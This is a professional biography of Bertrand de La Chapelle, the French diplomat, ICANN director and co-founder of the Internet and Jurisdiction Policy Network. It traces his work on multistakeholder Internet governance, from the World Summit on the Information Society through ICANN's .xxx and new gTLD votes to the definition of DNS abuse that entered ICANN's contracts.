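# Bertrand de La Chapelle (1958–2026): a professional biography

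## Who was Bertrand de La Chapelle, and how did he come to Internet policy?

Bertrand de La Chapelle (1958–2026) was a French engineer, diplomat and entrepreneur who spent some 25 years working out how governments, companies and civil society could make Internet policy together. He served as France's envoy for the information society from 2006 to 2010 and as a director of ICANN, the corporation that coordinates Internet domain names, from 2010 to 2013. He also co-founded the Internet and Jurisdiction Policy Network and the Datasphere Initiative. He died in Paris on 26 August 2026. Pierre Bonis, who runs Afnic, the registry for France's .fr domain, wrote the next day in *Bertrand de la Chapelle, une incarnation de la gouvernance de l’internet* (2026) that few people had thought through, organised and practised dialogue among all the parties as he had. Brazil's Internet Steering Committee,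 CGI.br, called him a pioneer of the method in its *Statement of Condolence* (2026). These tributes came from friends and colleagues. The obituary in the German newsletter Domain Brief, *Bertrand de La Chapelle, Gründer des Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network, ist gestorben*, was cooler. It said he had brought governments, companies and civil society together to discuss whose law applies on a network without borders, but had not settled the question.

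The method is called multistakeholder governance, in which governments, companies, civil society and technical experts all take part in making policy, instead of governments alone. De La Chapelle first practised it on a large scale at the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a United Nations summit that met in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. In *The Operational Aspects of the World Summit on the Information Society*, Stauffacher (2004), the Swiss ambassador in charge of hosting the summit, counted more than 12,000 participants at Geneva, including 54 heads of state and government. GISWatch's *WSIS* ranks the summit as the largest single event in a decade of international debate on information technology, though the public paid it little attention.

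WSIS led to the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly UN discussion forum that takes no binding decisions. ICANN, which is older, is a non-profit corporation. Governments advise its board through the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) but do not run the corporation. In an interview with Bhatta, *A fragile experiment is under way*, De La Chapelle explained that ICANN deals with the network itself and its domain names, while the IGF deals with how people use the network.

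### Training and first diplomatic posts

De La Chapelle studied at three of the schools from which the French state has traditionally drawn its senior officials: École Polytechnique, which trains engineers, then Sciences Po Paris (1983), then the École nationale d'administration, or ENA (1986). Sources give two dates for Polytechnique. ICANN gave 1978 in the biography it published in 2010, when its nominating committee chose him for the board, and CGI.br gave the same year. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that organised WSIS, gave 1981 in an earlier notice, *Biography of Bertrand de la Chapelle*. He probably entered in 1978 and graduated in 1981, since Polytechnique's former students identify themselves by their year of entry and the course then took three years. His age supports this. He was 67 when he died, according to the Datasphere Initiative's *Bertrand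 de La Chapelle*, so he was 19 for most of 1978, about the age when students enter the school.

He joined the diplomatic service in 1986, straight from ENA. His first post at the Foreign Ministry was on the German desk, which handled Franco-German relations, according to ICANNWiki, a wiki about ICANN and the people around it. He then became an adviser to the minister for European affairs. *The UN ICT Task Force and the Geneva Follow-up*, a short paper by de La Chapelle from about 2003, ends with a biographical note that dates the adviser post to 1986–87. This note is the best evidence for the dates. According to Domain Brief, he moved to the minister's office in 1987 as a "technical adviser", a normal rank on a French minister's personal staff that doesn't imply work on technology. If the German desk did come first, he was there for only some months. None of these accounts gives the minister's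 name or anything specific about the years from 1987 to 1990.

### Innovation 128 and Virtools

In 1990 he left for the private sector. He set up and directed the consulting department of Innovation 128, a French technology monitoring and competitive intelligence firm that tracked new inventions, products and rivals for its clients. He stayed until 1994.

His next company was Virtools, a Paris software company founded in 1993. The other co-founder on record is Bertrand Duplat, an engineer, and Paris College of Art's *Bertrand Duplat* credits him with inventing the program's visual programming interface. Virtools let users make 3D models move and respond to whoever was using them, by arranging elements on a screen instead of writing every instruction as code. People with no training in 3D modelling could therefore build something interactive. A shop designer could follow a typical customer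 through a virtual supermarket, and a car maker could study how a driver sits and reaches while driving through a city. Game studios also used it. By about 2003, according to de La Chapelle's note, Virtools was selling in 22 countries and Microsoft had certified it for the Xbox console.

He was president of the company from 1994 to 1998. His own note, ICANN's biography and the Datasphere Initiative's memorial page all give that title. CGI.br and the World Policy Conference's *Bertrand de La Chapelle* call him "CEO", and ICANNWiki uses both titles. The difference probably comes from translation. The head of a French company has commonly been its *président-directeur général*, who chairs the board and runs the business, and English has no single word for that. The older evidence supports "president".

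His departure date matters more, because many short biographies skip from his role at Virtools to the company's sale. Dassault Systèmes, the French maker of design software, bought Virtools in July 2005 for about 12 million euros (Dassault Systèmes, 2005). By then Hervé Yahi was chief executive. Dassault Systèmes's announcement introduced Duplat as "founder and CTO" and did not mention de La Chapelle. The omission is weak evidence that he was not a co-founder, since he had left seven years earlier and a buyer has little reason to list former managers. But his departure does limit what he can be credited with, because he led Virtools only through its first years and other people built the business that Dassault Systèmes bought.

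### Back at the Foreign Ministry

He returned to government to head the Mission for New Information and Communication Technologies, a small unit at the Foreign Ministry. His note gives the dates as 1999 to 2002, but Domain Brief gives 1998 as the start. 1999 is the safer date because the note comes from him and is more than twenty years older.

De La Chapelle and a colleague, Béatrice Pluchon, recruited Bonis to the unit in 2001. In his tribute for Afnic, Bonis stressed that the unit was a "mission", not a bureau or a sub-directorate, and that its staff had to travel, carry a message abroad, listen to the replies and persuade people. He remembered the ministry as rather conservative, and the work as getting people who did not know one another to talk. Bonis was writing 25 years later and in grief, but his is the only first-hand account of de La Chapelle at work in these years.

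The post gave him a seat on the Digital Opportunity Task Force, or DOT Force, which the G8 governments launched at their Okinawa summit in July 2000 to find ways of spreading information technology to poorer countries. Its members included companies and non-profit organisations as well as officials, and ICANNWiki counts it among the first multistakeholder efforts in the field. According to his own note, de La Chapelle belonged to it as head of the ministry's unit, so his membership falls between 2000 and 2002. ICANNWiki lists him as a member "beginning in 1998", which cannot be right because the task force did not yet exist.

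The DOT Force was a working example of multistakeholder governance, to which he would devote the rest of his career, and he began studying the subject while he was a member. According to ITU's notice, he devoted 2001 and 2002 to multistakeholder mechanisms for global governance. In his own note, he wrote that he spent two years developing a research programme on global governance at IFRI, the French institute of international relations. These are presumably the same two years, which would mean that the research overlapped with the end of his time at the ministry. ICANN also dated his promotion of multistakeholder governance from 2001. He was 42 then and had divided his career about equally between the state and private business.

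### OpenWSIS and WSIS-online

WSIS gave him somewhere to try the idea out. According to Bonis, he attended the summit's long preparations first as a diplomat and then for civil society. He took part for civil society through the OpenWSIS Initiative, which he helped to start in December 2002.

Organisations around the world were planning workshops and consultations for 2003 to prepare for the summit, but nobody could tell them how far civil society and companies would be able to take part in it, and most hesitated to commit themselves. OpenWSIS began in response. Its founders set out three aims in *The OpenWSIS Initiative* (2003), a notice that ITU carried with de La Chapelle as the contact. They wanted to make the case for involving civil society and business, to put "convenors" (bodies holding separate meetings on the same subject) in touch with each other, and to run a space where convenors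 could hold joint workshops at Palexpo, the exhibition centre where the summit would meet. They hoped each workshop would end with an agreed statement of the problem, which new multistakeholder groups would then work on between Geneva and Tunis.

Something close to the third aim came about, though the Swiss hosts had been planning it before OpenWSIS existed. At a workshop in Coppet in December 2001, they sketched a networked series of events to run beside the official summit, and in February 2003 they called for proposals. The resulting programme had more than 300 conferences, debates and exhibitions in a single week. Maurice Strong, a special adviser to the Swiss, chaired the twelve-member committee that managed the selection, and de La Chapelle was a member. He therefore helped carry out the plan, but there is no good evidence that he devised it. Stauffacher acknowledged that the number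 of events confused and overloaded participants, and that the organisers tried to sort the programme into categories too late to help.

The search engine on the website WSIS-online (wsis-online.net) did help. Switzerland initiated the site and financed it with 150,000 Swiss francs, two thirds of which came from the Swiss development agency and its partner, the Global Knowledge Partnership. It opened on 13 October 2003, eight weeks before the summit. Visitors could look up any event, the organisation behind it and the projects on show, and event organisers could open discussion forums. During the summit, staff updated the site continuously, added video interviews and used its database to feed the programme screens in the aisles of Palexpo. Civil society had a section that its own team ran independently.

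De La Chapelle's share in building the site is hard to measure. Stauffacher credited its concept and content to Marianne Kopf, who co-wrote the report with him. De La Chapelle appears in the same list of the Swiss secretariat's team, but under the name of OpenWSIS. His title of director is well documented for the period after Geneva, when an association under Swiss law took over the site. Stauffacher was the association's chairman by 2005, according to a United Nations biographical note.

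In this second phase, WSIS-online became a place for argument as well as information. On 8 March 2004 it opened a forum on Internet governance, then the most disputed subject in the WSIS process. Governments had left Geneva without even agreeing on what the term covered, and WGIG, the UN's Working Group on Internet Governance, had to begin by drafting a definition. Isis International's *New WSIS online forum focuses on internet governance* (2004) describes the forum's rules. Anyone with a valid e-mail address could register and write in English or French. Contributions had to be short, and moderators kept each thread to its subject. The organisers promised regular summaries in six languages, and the archive stayed open to all. The forum answered a complaint from civil society groups that they had been shut out of the official meetings on the subject.

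De La Chapelle set out why he thought such tools mattered in his paper on the UN ICT Task Force, a UN body that brought governments, companies and civil society together. The action plan that governments were to adopt in Geneva needed the work of countless organisations that would never attend a summit. He argued that if one institution were put in charge of it, the rest would conclude that nobody needed them. He preferred to let everyone with an interest in an issue find each other online, form a group and move at their own pace, while the task force's senior members mainly monitored progress. He also asked those members to support the most promising online platforms. He was not neutral on this point, since he convened one such initiative himself. The scheme also leaves open who would act if no group formed around a difficult issue.

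At the July 2003 preparatory meeting in Paris, he made a related argument directly to governments, speaking for the civil society caucus on follow-up. His text survives as *Civil Society comments on Point E of the Action Plan*. He told the delegates that everyone agreed governments could not carry out the plan alone, so the body overseeing it had to be multistakeholder, and so did the negotiation that would design that body. The second demand was more ambitious, because governments often consult outsiders about carrying out a decision, but he wanted outsiders present while governments were still deciding how decisions would be made.

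By 2005 the demand had become a list of drafting changes. Speaking again for civil society, now as director of WSIS-online, de La Chapelle proposed in *Contribution on the Chapter one of the document* a multistakeholder team for each theme of the action plan, under the responsibility of the UN Secretary-General. International organisations would support these teams according to their competence, which he hoped would prevent turf fights between agencies. A body formed largely as the UN had formed WGIG would coordinate the teams, and every country would set up a national forum. He called the proposals a "laundry list" and left the teams' mandate and lifespan for later, although he called both questions essential.

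He made these speeches for civil society while working with the host government's team, and he had been a French official until the year before the Geneva summit. Domain Brief reports that he worked in the summit's secretariat from 2003 to 2006. That most likely refers to the Swiss hosts' secretariat, which was separate from the summit's own. It was closing its office in the first half of 2004, so it cannot explain the later years. WSIS-online could explain them up to the Tunis summit of November 2005, where governments agreed to create the IGF. A few months later he was back in government service as France's envoy to the same discussions.

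## What did he do as French envoy and as an ICANN director?

De La Chapelle was France's Thematic Ambassador and Special Envoy for the Information Society from 2006 to 2010. A thematic ambassador represents France on a subject instead of in a country. President Jacques Chirac created the first of these posts in 1998, and his successor, Nicolas Sarkozy, added many more. One deputy in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, objected in a parliamentary question that there were now 28 of these ambassadors, that they had no embassies and that most were not diplomats. The deputy could not see why the Foreign Ministry needed ambassadors for bioethics or social cohesion. A 2020 report for the Sénat, the upper house, found that since 2009 most holders had been civil servants, chiefly from the Foreign Ministry itself. The deputy's complaint about non-diplomats applied less to De La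 Chapelle, who had already served in the ministry twice.

France still had a diplomat working on his subject in 2020, when Henri Verdier was ambassador for digital affairs. The think tank Renaissance Numérique reports in *Quel ambassadeur pour le numérique en 2025 ?* (2025) that some people trace such posts back to WSIS.

His work as envoy followed from what governments had agreed at Tunis. According to a biography on the website of RightsCon, a conference on digital rights, he took part in all the follow-up to WSIS and in the IGF. In 2008 he also sat on the IGF's Multistakeholder Advisory Group, which plans the forum's programme. He had spoken for civil society at the summit and now represented a government in this UN group, which already included members from companies and civil society.

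He also represented France in the GAC and was one of its vice-chairs. Under ICANN's bylaws, the board must take the committee's advice into account and may reject it only if it explains why and first tries in good faith to find a solution both sides can accept. In *ICANN replaces three directors*, the trade reporter Kevin Murphy (2010) called de La Chapelle one of the committee's most vocal members. Murphy thought he was doing more than any other government representative to build bridges with the rest of ICANN over "morality and public order", the label for a dispute about domain endings that some countries would find offensive. This is one reporter's opinion, but it is better evidence than the tributes of 2026 because Murphy gave it at the time and from outside the committee.

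### From the GAC to the board

On 7 September 2010 ICANN's Nominating Committee, which recruits part of the organisation's leadership, announced that it had chosen him for the board. It had received 82 applications for seven posts, three of them board seats. The other two board seats went to Cherine Chalaby, an Egyptian with a background in technology consulting, and Erika Mann, a German former member of the European Parliament. All three were to take their seats at the end of the annual meeting in Cartagena, Colombia, on 10 December (ICANN, 2010).

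De La Chapelle could not remain French envoy while serving on ICANN's board. The bylaws barred government officials from the board, including anyone whose main function in a government was "to develop or influence governmental or public policies", which was exactly the envoy's role. In a letter to the committee dated 20 August, de La Chapelle (2010) quoted the rule and promised to leave the ministry before joining the board. He knew that parts of the ICANN community were sensitive about governments, and he wanted to settle the matter early.

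Directors were volunteers at the time, so he was giving up a salary for an unpaid seat. He also wrote in the letter that he planned to spend the next few months looking for several sources of income, to limit the risk of a conflict of interest. One of them was presumably the Académie diplomatique internationale in Paris. CESE's *Audition de M. Bertrand de la CHAPELLE (ICANN)* (2013), the French advisory council's notice of his July 2013 hearing on Internet governance, lists him as the academy's director of programmes.

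He believed he was the first person the committee had chosen directly from the GAC. Murphy initially reported that de La Chapelle was the first GAC member to join the board, but changed "first" to "second" after a reader pointed out that Paul Twomey had chaired the GAC before joining the board as ICANN's chief executive. The correction does not affect de La Chapelle's narrower claim, because Twomey's seat came with the chief executive's job.

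On the board, he repeatedly raised the way ICANN made policy. In March 2011 the directors discussed 27 recommendations from a team that had reviewed ICANN's accountability under the Affirmation of Commitments, ICANN's 2009 agreement with the US government. According to the ICANN transcript, de La Chapelle described the agreement as a move from answering to "one major actor" to answering to the global community. He asked for comments above all on how the stakeholder groups dealt with one another, a subject he admitted having raised "often and often". In June he joined the board's Structural Improvements Committee, which handled reviews of ICANN's component bodies.

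### The vote on .xxx

His first major vote came three months after he joined, at the same March meeting in San Francisco. It concerned ICM Registry's application to run .xxx, a domain ending for pornography. The company had applied in a 2004 round for "sponsored" domains, which required each applicant to show broad support from the community its domain would serve. In 2005 the board agreed to negotiate a contract. In 2007 a later board reconsidered the application, found too little community support and rejected it. In February 2010 an independent review panel declared that the 2005 board had already settled the question of support and that the later board should not have reopened it.

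ICANN accepted part of that finding and resumed negotiations. ICM offered a new contract with extra safeguards to address objections from governments and others. ICANN received more than 700 public comments, but few were about the contract's terms. On 10 December 2010, the day de La Chapelle took his seat, the board announced that it intended to sign once it had consulted the GAC, so the new directors inherited a nearly complete decision.

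The GAC was unhappy but had not given a clear instruction. It had said earlier that several of its members were "emphatically opposed" to .xxx on public policy grounds. In San Francisco it added that no government actively supported the domain. Some members also feared that countries would block .xxx, and that this might lead to rival national naming systems. *How ICANN overruled governments on .xxx* (Murphy, 2011) described the final consultation, held the day before the vote, as terse and ten minutes long.

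The board read this advice very literally. It reasoned that the 2004 rules had never required the GAC's active support, and that the committee had not advised it to approve or reject the domain. Governments already used blocking, and the board saw no evidence that .xxx would change the results. Even so, the board conceded in ICANN's *Adopted Board Resolutions* (2011) that the two sides had reached no mutually acceptable solution, and it gave reasons "why the GAC advice was not followed". According to Murphy, this was the first time ICANN had explicitly overruled governments.

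The motion passed by 9 votes to 3 with 4 abstentions, according to eWeek's *ICANN Approves .XXX Domain for Adult Web Content* (2011). George Sadowsky, Katim Touray and Kuo-Wei Wu voted against. De La Chapelle voted in favour, and ICANN's *Transcript of Director Voting Statements for Resolutions 2011.03.18.23* (2011) records the speech in which he explained his vote.

He began by agreeing with much of what Sadowsky and Touray had just said against the domain. He insisted that the board was free to refuse and that the consequences of refusing would not be "earth-shattering". But he doubted that refusing would end the dispute. The motion authorised ICANN to sign a contract, so defeating it would only leave the contract unsigned. A formal rejection would need another vote, which might not win a majority either. He said "this game can go on forever". He also expected lawsuits but did not think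 they were the problem.

His main argument was that if the board rejected .xxx, somebody would apply for it again once ICANN opened the domain system to new gTLDs. At the same meeting, the board set 20 June as its target for final approval of that opening. A new applicant would have no reason to take on the burden of a sponsoring community and its restrictions, and he judged that such an application would succeed. He therefore saw a choice between a .xxx with some controls now and one with none in a few years. He concluded that the first served the global public interest better and that approving it did not insult other cultures. He also held that it was not for ICANN to decide whether pornography belonged on the Internet.

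A second-hand summary circulated on an ICANN mailing list reported him as arguing that .xxx would find another way in, "with added inconvenience", but left out his actual concern, which was losing the controls.

Sadowsky's case against .xxx was longer and had five parts. He thought that ICM's community support was "illusory", that the 2005 board had made a fundamental error, and that ICANN should not have accepted the panel's finding. His fourth argument, both technical and political, was that countries would filter the domain, and ICANN would for the first time have taken a step that might directly encourage filtering. That could give repressive governments an excuse and eventually help to break up the single root, the master list of domain endings on which the whole system depends. Finally, he argued that ICANN had a duty to the global public interest and was about to let procedure override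 it. He said that his vote was not about adult entertainment, on which his views were liberal, or about free speech, since publishers could put the same material online without .xxx.

Sadowsky and de La Chapelle agreed that pornography was not the issue and that the criterion was the global public interest, but they disagreed about who could judge that interest. Sadowsky said that an average person would see ICANN's debates as those of "a small exclusive club of affluent people" who knew little of other cultures. De La Chapelle accepted the description ("We are privileged") but replied that a small group could still weigh the arguments and try to work out what was best globally.

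Touray raised the objection one might have expected from de La Chapelle, a former vice-chair of the GAC. He warned that setting aside the committee's advice would poison relations with governments, some of which would be happy to see ICANN gone. De La Chapelle never really answered him. He said that the board had considered cultural sensitivities and that the issue was not mainly between a small minority and the world's governments. His years in the GAC had evidently not persuaded him that governments' unease should count as a veto, particularly when they had stopped short of asking for one.

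His reasons also differed from those of some directors on his own side. Rita Rodin Johnston had voted against .xxx in 2007 and now voted for it because she felt bound to respect ICANN's processes, however flawed. De La Chapelle argued from the consequences of the decision instead. His case was more flexible but depended on two predictions. The first, that an open round was coming, proved right within months. Nobody could test the second, that an uncontrolled .xxx would get through that round, because ICM already had the domain.

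The value of the controls was also doubtful. The day after the vote, John Levine, a consultant, pointed out in CircleID's *ICANN Approves .XXX Again* (2011) that earlier sponsored domains had passed the same test of community support and then failed to attract their communities. For example, .coop had only about 7,000 names, though there were tens of millions of co-operatives. If sponsorship had meant so little elsewhere, a sponsored .xxx was perhaps not much better than an unsponsored one. But this objection weakens Johnston's argument more than de La Chapelle's, since ICM's contract contained safeguards whether or not the industry supported it. Sadowsky was at least right to expect filtering. Saudi Arabia had already said it would block .xxx, and India announced the same within a week.

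### Opening the domain system

The board made its larger decision on 20 June 2011 in Singapore, when it voted to let organisations apply for new gTLDs of their own choosing. Applications would open on 12 January 2012 and close on 12 April, with an evaluation fee of 185,000 dollars. ICANN had worked on the policy since 2005 and approved its main principles in 2008.

The motion passed by 13 votes to 1 with 2 abstentions, according to ICANN's *Preliminary Report* (2011). Murphy's *New gTLD program approved* (2011) named Sadowsky as the opponent and Bruce Tonkin and Mike Silber as the abstainers. The chairman, Peter Dengate Thrush, also polled the directors one by one for the record, and de La Chapelle answered "Oui", according to ICANN's *Board Session* (2011).

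Before the vote, each director had to declare any conflict of interest. Tonkin stood aside because he worked for Melbourne IT, a company that sold domain names. De La Chapelle declared no conflict, and he had declared none in the .xxx vote either. Tonkin and Sébastien Bachollet had both abstained from that vote because of their outside connections. Bachollet had been offered a place on the board of .xxx's sponsoring organisation.

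De La Chapelle then seconded a motion that mattered more for a former GAC official. It recorded that the board and the committee had failed to agree on a few remaining issues, and it adopted the board's reasons for not following the committee's advice on them. This time the two sides had discussed their differences for much longer, meeting in Brussels, San Francisco and Singapore and holding a conference call in between. The board had changed the rules several times as a result. The day before the vote, for instance, it agreed to protect certain Red Cross and Olympic names in the first round.

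He spoke only after the vote, during the thanks to the community. He described domain endings as a common resource, the "semantic spectrum", and said ICANN's task was to find fair rules for sharing it. Governments usually do this kind of work, as when they allocate radio frequencies, but he thought ICANN had shown that a community open to anyone could do it too. He admitted that reconciling the global public interest with the national interests represented in the GAC was very difficult, and added that "nobody is better placed than I am to understand the tension". He said the long argument with the GAC had been a stress test that left ICANN's procedures stronger.

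He compared the programme to an airport. ICANN had agreed the master plan in 2008 and was now opening the facilities, and companies would soon apply to take off in planes large and small. He expected unforeseen problems. He asked applicants not to exploit loopholes and to "build nice planes" so that ICANN would not need more regulation. The request was hopeful, since these businesses were about to compete for valuable names and he offered no way to enforce it.

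Several colleagues were less sure that the process had proved itself. Silber supported new gTLDs but abstained because the board had still been settling substantive points late the night before, to meet deadlines that he called "artificial and ego-driven". He could not honestly call that bottom-up policymaking. Sadowsky wanted to wait a few months until ICANN had resolved most of its differences with the GAC. Bachollet voted in favour but complained that in Singapore the board had debated with governments while the rest of the community had no equal chance to speak. De La Chapelle had good grounds for saying that an open community could produce detailed rules, but his claim that the procedures had come out stronger was harder to support when the board had just overridden the GAC on the points still in dispute.

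### Leaving the board

His term ended in November 2013. The Nominating Committee gave his seat to Bruno Lanvin, an economist at the business school INSEAD who had spent twenty years at the United Nations. It kept Chalaby and Mann, who had joined the board with him. The bylaws allowed him two more three-year terms. Murphy (2013), in *Economist replaces de La Chapelle on ICANN board*, called him one of ICANN's "most vocal and active directors" but did not know whether he had applied for a second term, so his departure does not show that the committee rejected him.

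Murphy (2026), in *Former ICANN director Bertrand de La Chapelle dies*, remembered him as a frequent and often flamboyant presence at ICANN's public meetings long after he had left the board. By then he worked mainly on the Internet and Jurisdiction Project, which he had helped to launch while still a director.

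## What was the Internet and Jurisdiction Policy Network, and what did it achieve under him?

The Internet and Jurisdiction Policy Network (I and J) worked from Paris on the question of whose law applies to what people do online. De La Chapelle and Paul Fehlinger founded it in 2012 as the Internet and Jurisdiction Project. Its clearest result is a definition of domain name abuse that ended up in ICANN's contracts.

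### One post, four countries

Suppose a woman in France publishes a post mocking the king of Thailand. French law allows it, but Thai law makes insulting the king a crime. The platform is American and keeps the post on a server in Ireland. A Thai court orders the company to remove it. If the company deletes the post everywhere, a Thai court has in effect decided what people in France may read. The company could instead hide it only from visitors connecting from Thailand, but some will get around this by appearing to connect from elsewhere. If the Thai police also ask for the writer's name, the United States, Ireland and France may each claim a say in whether the company can hand it over.

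Now suppose she puts the same text on her own website, at an address ending in .com. An American company runs .com, so a US court could order it to switch the address off, even if the writer, her server and nearly all her readers were in Europe. ICANN's Security and Stability Advisory Committee pointed out in SSAC (2021) that a domain company cannot remove a single page. It can only disable the whole domain, including the e-mail addresses that depend on it.

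De La Chapelle set out the legal side of this in *Sovereignty and the Geography of Cyberspace* (2012), an essay on the industry site CircleID. Courts and governments can claim authority over online activity based on where the users, data centres or domain operators are, or where the company is incorporated. These criteria overlap and national laws differ, so several countries can have a plausible claim to authority over the same post. Five years later, he told an IGF session that most of the world was waiting on the results of a few court cases, according to Digital Watch's *IGF 2017* (2017).

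### Launch and funding

According to the network's own *History*, consultations in 2011 helped prepare the project, and that year's Internet Governance Forum (IGF) in Nairobi helped the founders find seed funding. They launched the project in January 2012 in partnership with the Académie diplomatique internationale, with de La Chapelle as project director and Fehlinger as project manager. They were the only staff until at least 2014, though by late 2012 they were working with more than 50 participants, according to *IGF 2012 Workshop Proposal No 154* (2012).

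By January 2014 de La Chapelle worked for Kipling Seminars, which he described in a declaration of interests for ICANN as the entity "supporting and managing" the project. In another, undated declaration, he said the project aimed to create a due-process framework for three kinds of cross-border request in disputes about speech: seizing domains, taking down content and identifying users. Due process here meant clear rules, documented decisions, proportionate measures and a way to appeal. This aim was narrower than settling whose law applies in general, because countries could keep their different laws and still agree on how to make and answer such requests.

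The two declarations also name some of the network's funders. In the undated one, he named Google, which was applying to run new gTLDs, and said there were twelve other contributors with no connection to ICANN. In January 2014 he listed Google, Disney, Public Interest Registry (PIR), which runs .org, and the operators of Australia's .au, Brazil's .br and France's .fr as present or past funders from the ICANN community. He gave no amounts or dates, so the declarations do not show which funders paid while he was on ICANN's board.

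### How the network worked

The founders began in April 2012 by setting up an "observatory" of outside experts, mostly academics, who watched for court rulings, new laws and company decisions that illustrated the conflict. At the end of its first year, the Internet & Jurisdiction Project reported that its database held over 500 cases. The experts ranked them, and the top 20 went into a monthly newsletter called *Retrospect*, which had about 220 subscribers.

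The founders then used this material in private meetings under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. At Stanford in September 2012, seven large companies, including Facebook, Google and Twitter, met civil society groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Privacy International. The companies described the growing demands on them to decide what content was acceptable. A separate meeting in Paris included the OECD, the Council of Europe and the European Commission. The results informed public sessions at the IGF, where one workshop examined US authorities' seizure of the rojadirecta domain. Participants there worried about *ex parte* procedures, in which a court hears only the side asking for the order.

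In 2015 the network divided its work into three programmes, on data, content and domains. The data programme chiefly dealt with how police in one country obtain electronic evidence held in another. From 2016 each programme went through a repeating cycle. The secretariat, which described itself as neutral and said it did no advocacy, wrote a "framing paper" that put the problem in terms all sides could accept. A global conference picked out areas where cooperation looked possible. A contact group of members from government, business, civil society and other fields then drafted options, and the next conference chose common objectives from them. The group then worked on detailed proposals, which anyone could adopt voluntarily.

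| Conference | Participants | Contact groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, November 2016, hosted by France | About 200, from over 40 countries | Over 60 members in 2017 | Areas for cooperation |
| Ottawa, February 2018, hosted by Canada | Over 200, from more than 40 countries | 120 members later in 2018 | Ottawa Roadmap, with the first agreed work plans |
| Berlin, June 2019, hosted by Germany | Almost 300, from more than 50 countries | Over 140 members in 2019 | Berlin Roadmap |

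By 2020 the network counted over 400 organisations in more than 70 countries in its community. All these figures are its own. They show that it could attract senior people and host governments, an achievement for a project that started with two staff.

### Sovereignty and the "legal arms race"

De La Chapelle began writing about the problem before the launch. In *Frontiers, Sovereignty and Cyberspace* (2011), he observed that the big platforms had turned the Internet into a full social and political space. In his 2012 essay, he asked what sovereignty could mean there. The traditional idea, which he traced to the 1648 Treaty of Westphalia, gives each state exclusive authority inside its own borders. But on a shared network, one state's decision can affect people in other states or even the whole network.

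He did not want states to respond by retreating behind national networks, because he thought this would destroy the Internet's benefits and create more conflicts than it solved. He argued instead that states must take responsibility for the effects of their decisions abroad. He saw this as a consequence of the equality of states, not a surrender of sovereignty, because two states are not equal in any useful sense if one can impose its rules on the other's citizens without answering for it.

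The essay is weaker on how to make states accept this. De La Chapelle noted that some states gain from the present arrangement because they host major platforms or infrastructure. Those states have the least reason to restrain themselves, and he did not suggest a body that could judge the harm they cause. He proposed new forms of cooperation on each issue between governments and everyone else involved, and hoped that states would keep the IGF's example in mind.

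He and Fehlinger sharpened the argument in a 2016 paper. In a passage that Domain Brief quoted, they wrote that actors who try to solve the problem alone "create a legal competition that makes the problem harder". De La Chapelle often called this competition a legal arms race. The two wanted cooperation "as transnational as the Internet itself".

De La Chapelle (2020) set out his alternative most fully in *Conflicts of laws about the Internet and "legal interoperability"*. As examples of the arms race he cited the US CLOUD Act, which covers data that American companies store abroad, and the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, which also applies to many companies outside the Union. He thought human society resembled a hypergraph, a mathematical structure that can join any number of points into a group, whereas an ordinary graph joins them only in pairs. Each point can belong to many groups,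 just as the same person is a citizen, an employee and a member of several online platforms, each with its own rules. A map of some 190 states shows only one or two of each person's memberships.

His solution was "legal interoperability". Technical protocols let separately run networks exchange data without becoming identical, and he thought "protocols of governance" could do the same for sets of rules, whether a state or a company had written them. National sovereignty would remain unchanged inside a country's borders, and the new approach would take over only where a decision had effects across a border. He compared national sovereignty to Newton's physics, which works well at ordinary speeds but needs relativity at very high ones.

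The comparison with networks is limited because network operators adopt a common protocol when they all gain from connecting, whereas governments that disagree about a post want opposite outcomes. SSAC, which borrowed the idea of legal interoperability from I and J, stated the condition for it more exactly, saying that voluntary standards appear where there is enough interest in lowering the cost of solving a shared problem. Hardly any government defends online fraud, but many would defend their own laws on blasphemy or defamation. This probably explains why the network's most visible success came in the domains programme and concerned fraud and malicious software.

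### From a contact group to ICANN's contracts

People at ICANN had argued for years about what counts as "DNS abuse", meaning abuse of the domain name system. The definition matters to registries, which run endings such as .org, and to registrars, which sell domain names to the public. If it covers all illegal material, these companies have to judge what anyone in the world may publish, but if it is too narrow, they can ignore obvious crime.

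The Ottawa conference gave the contact group the more manageable question of when a domain company may act against a name without its owner's consent. In 2019 the group separated technical abuse from harmful content and listed five kinds of technical abuse. They were malware (malicious software), botnets (infected computers under an attacker's control), phishing (tricking people into revealing information such as passwords), pharming (secretly redirecting people to fraudulent sites), and spam when it delivers any of the other four.

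Much of this list already existed. According to the registrar Enom, some registries' contracts with ICANN named pharming, phishing, malware and botnets as security threats. I and J added the limited definition of spam and wording that companies and governments had discussed together.

In 2019 eleven registries and registrars used the network's definitions in a voluntary code, the Framework to Address Abuse, which later had more than fifty signatories. In March 2021 SSAC took most of the text of its own definitions from that code and from I and J's document. ICANN's contract amendment (2023) lists the same five abuses and refers registrars to SSAC's report for their meaning. ICANN began enforcing the amended contracts on 5 April 2024. Public Interest Registry (PIR)'s *GAC Communiqués and Community Activity on DNS Abuse* (2024) also traces the contractual definition to I and J. PIR had funded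 the network, so it is not an independent source, but SSAC's acknowledgement and ICANN's text support its account.

The network's part in the new duty to act is harder to establish. The old contract required registrars to investigate complaints and respond "appropriately", but ICANN's compliance staff did not think this obliged registrars to do anything about the domain itself. Registrars must now act promptly once they have usable evidence. According to ICANN's *2024 Global Amendments to the 2013 Registrar Accreditation Agreement*, the registries and registrars proposed the negotiations themselves. PIR credits SSAC and a small team from ICANN's policy council with much of the momentum.

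In *DNS Abuse* (2023), on CircleID, De La Chapelle claimed only that five years of work in the contact group had "helped pave the way". He urged the companies to approve the amendments and went through them almost clause by clause. He liked the requirement for "actionable evidence", because many complaints are too poor to act on, and the freedom to choose a response that fits the harm. He also noticed that the draft required registries, but not registrars, to confirm receipt of complaints, and suggested extending the requirement to registrars. The September text included this change, but ICANN had opened the draft to public comment, so others may have asked for it too.

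He called the amendments a "litmus test" of whether multistakeholder governance could produce binding rules. He warned that if they failed, critics would conclude that such governance could not restrain irresponsible companies. His position was notable because the proposals of the network he led were all voluntary. He complained that some companies were still free-riding on the efforts of others, and voluntary norms do little about companies that don't want to follow them. Any definition I and J drafted could become compulsory only through ICANN's contracts.

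### Tools, reports and endorsements

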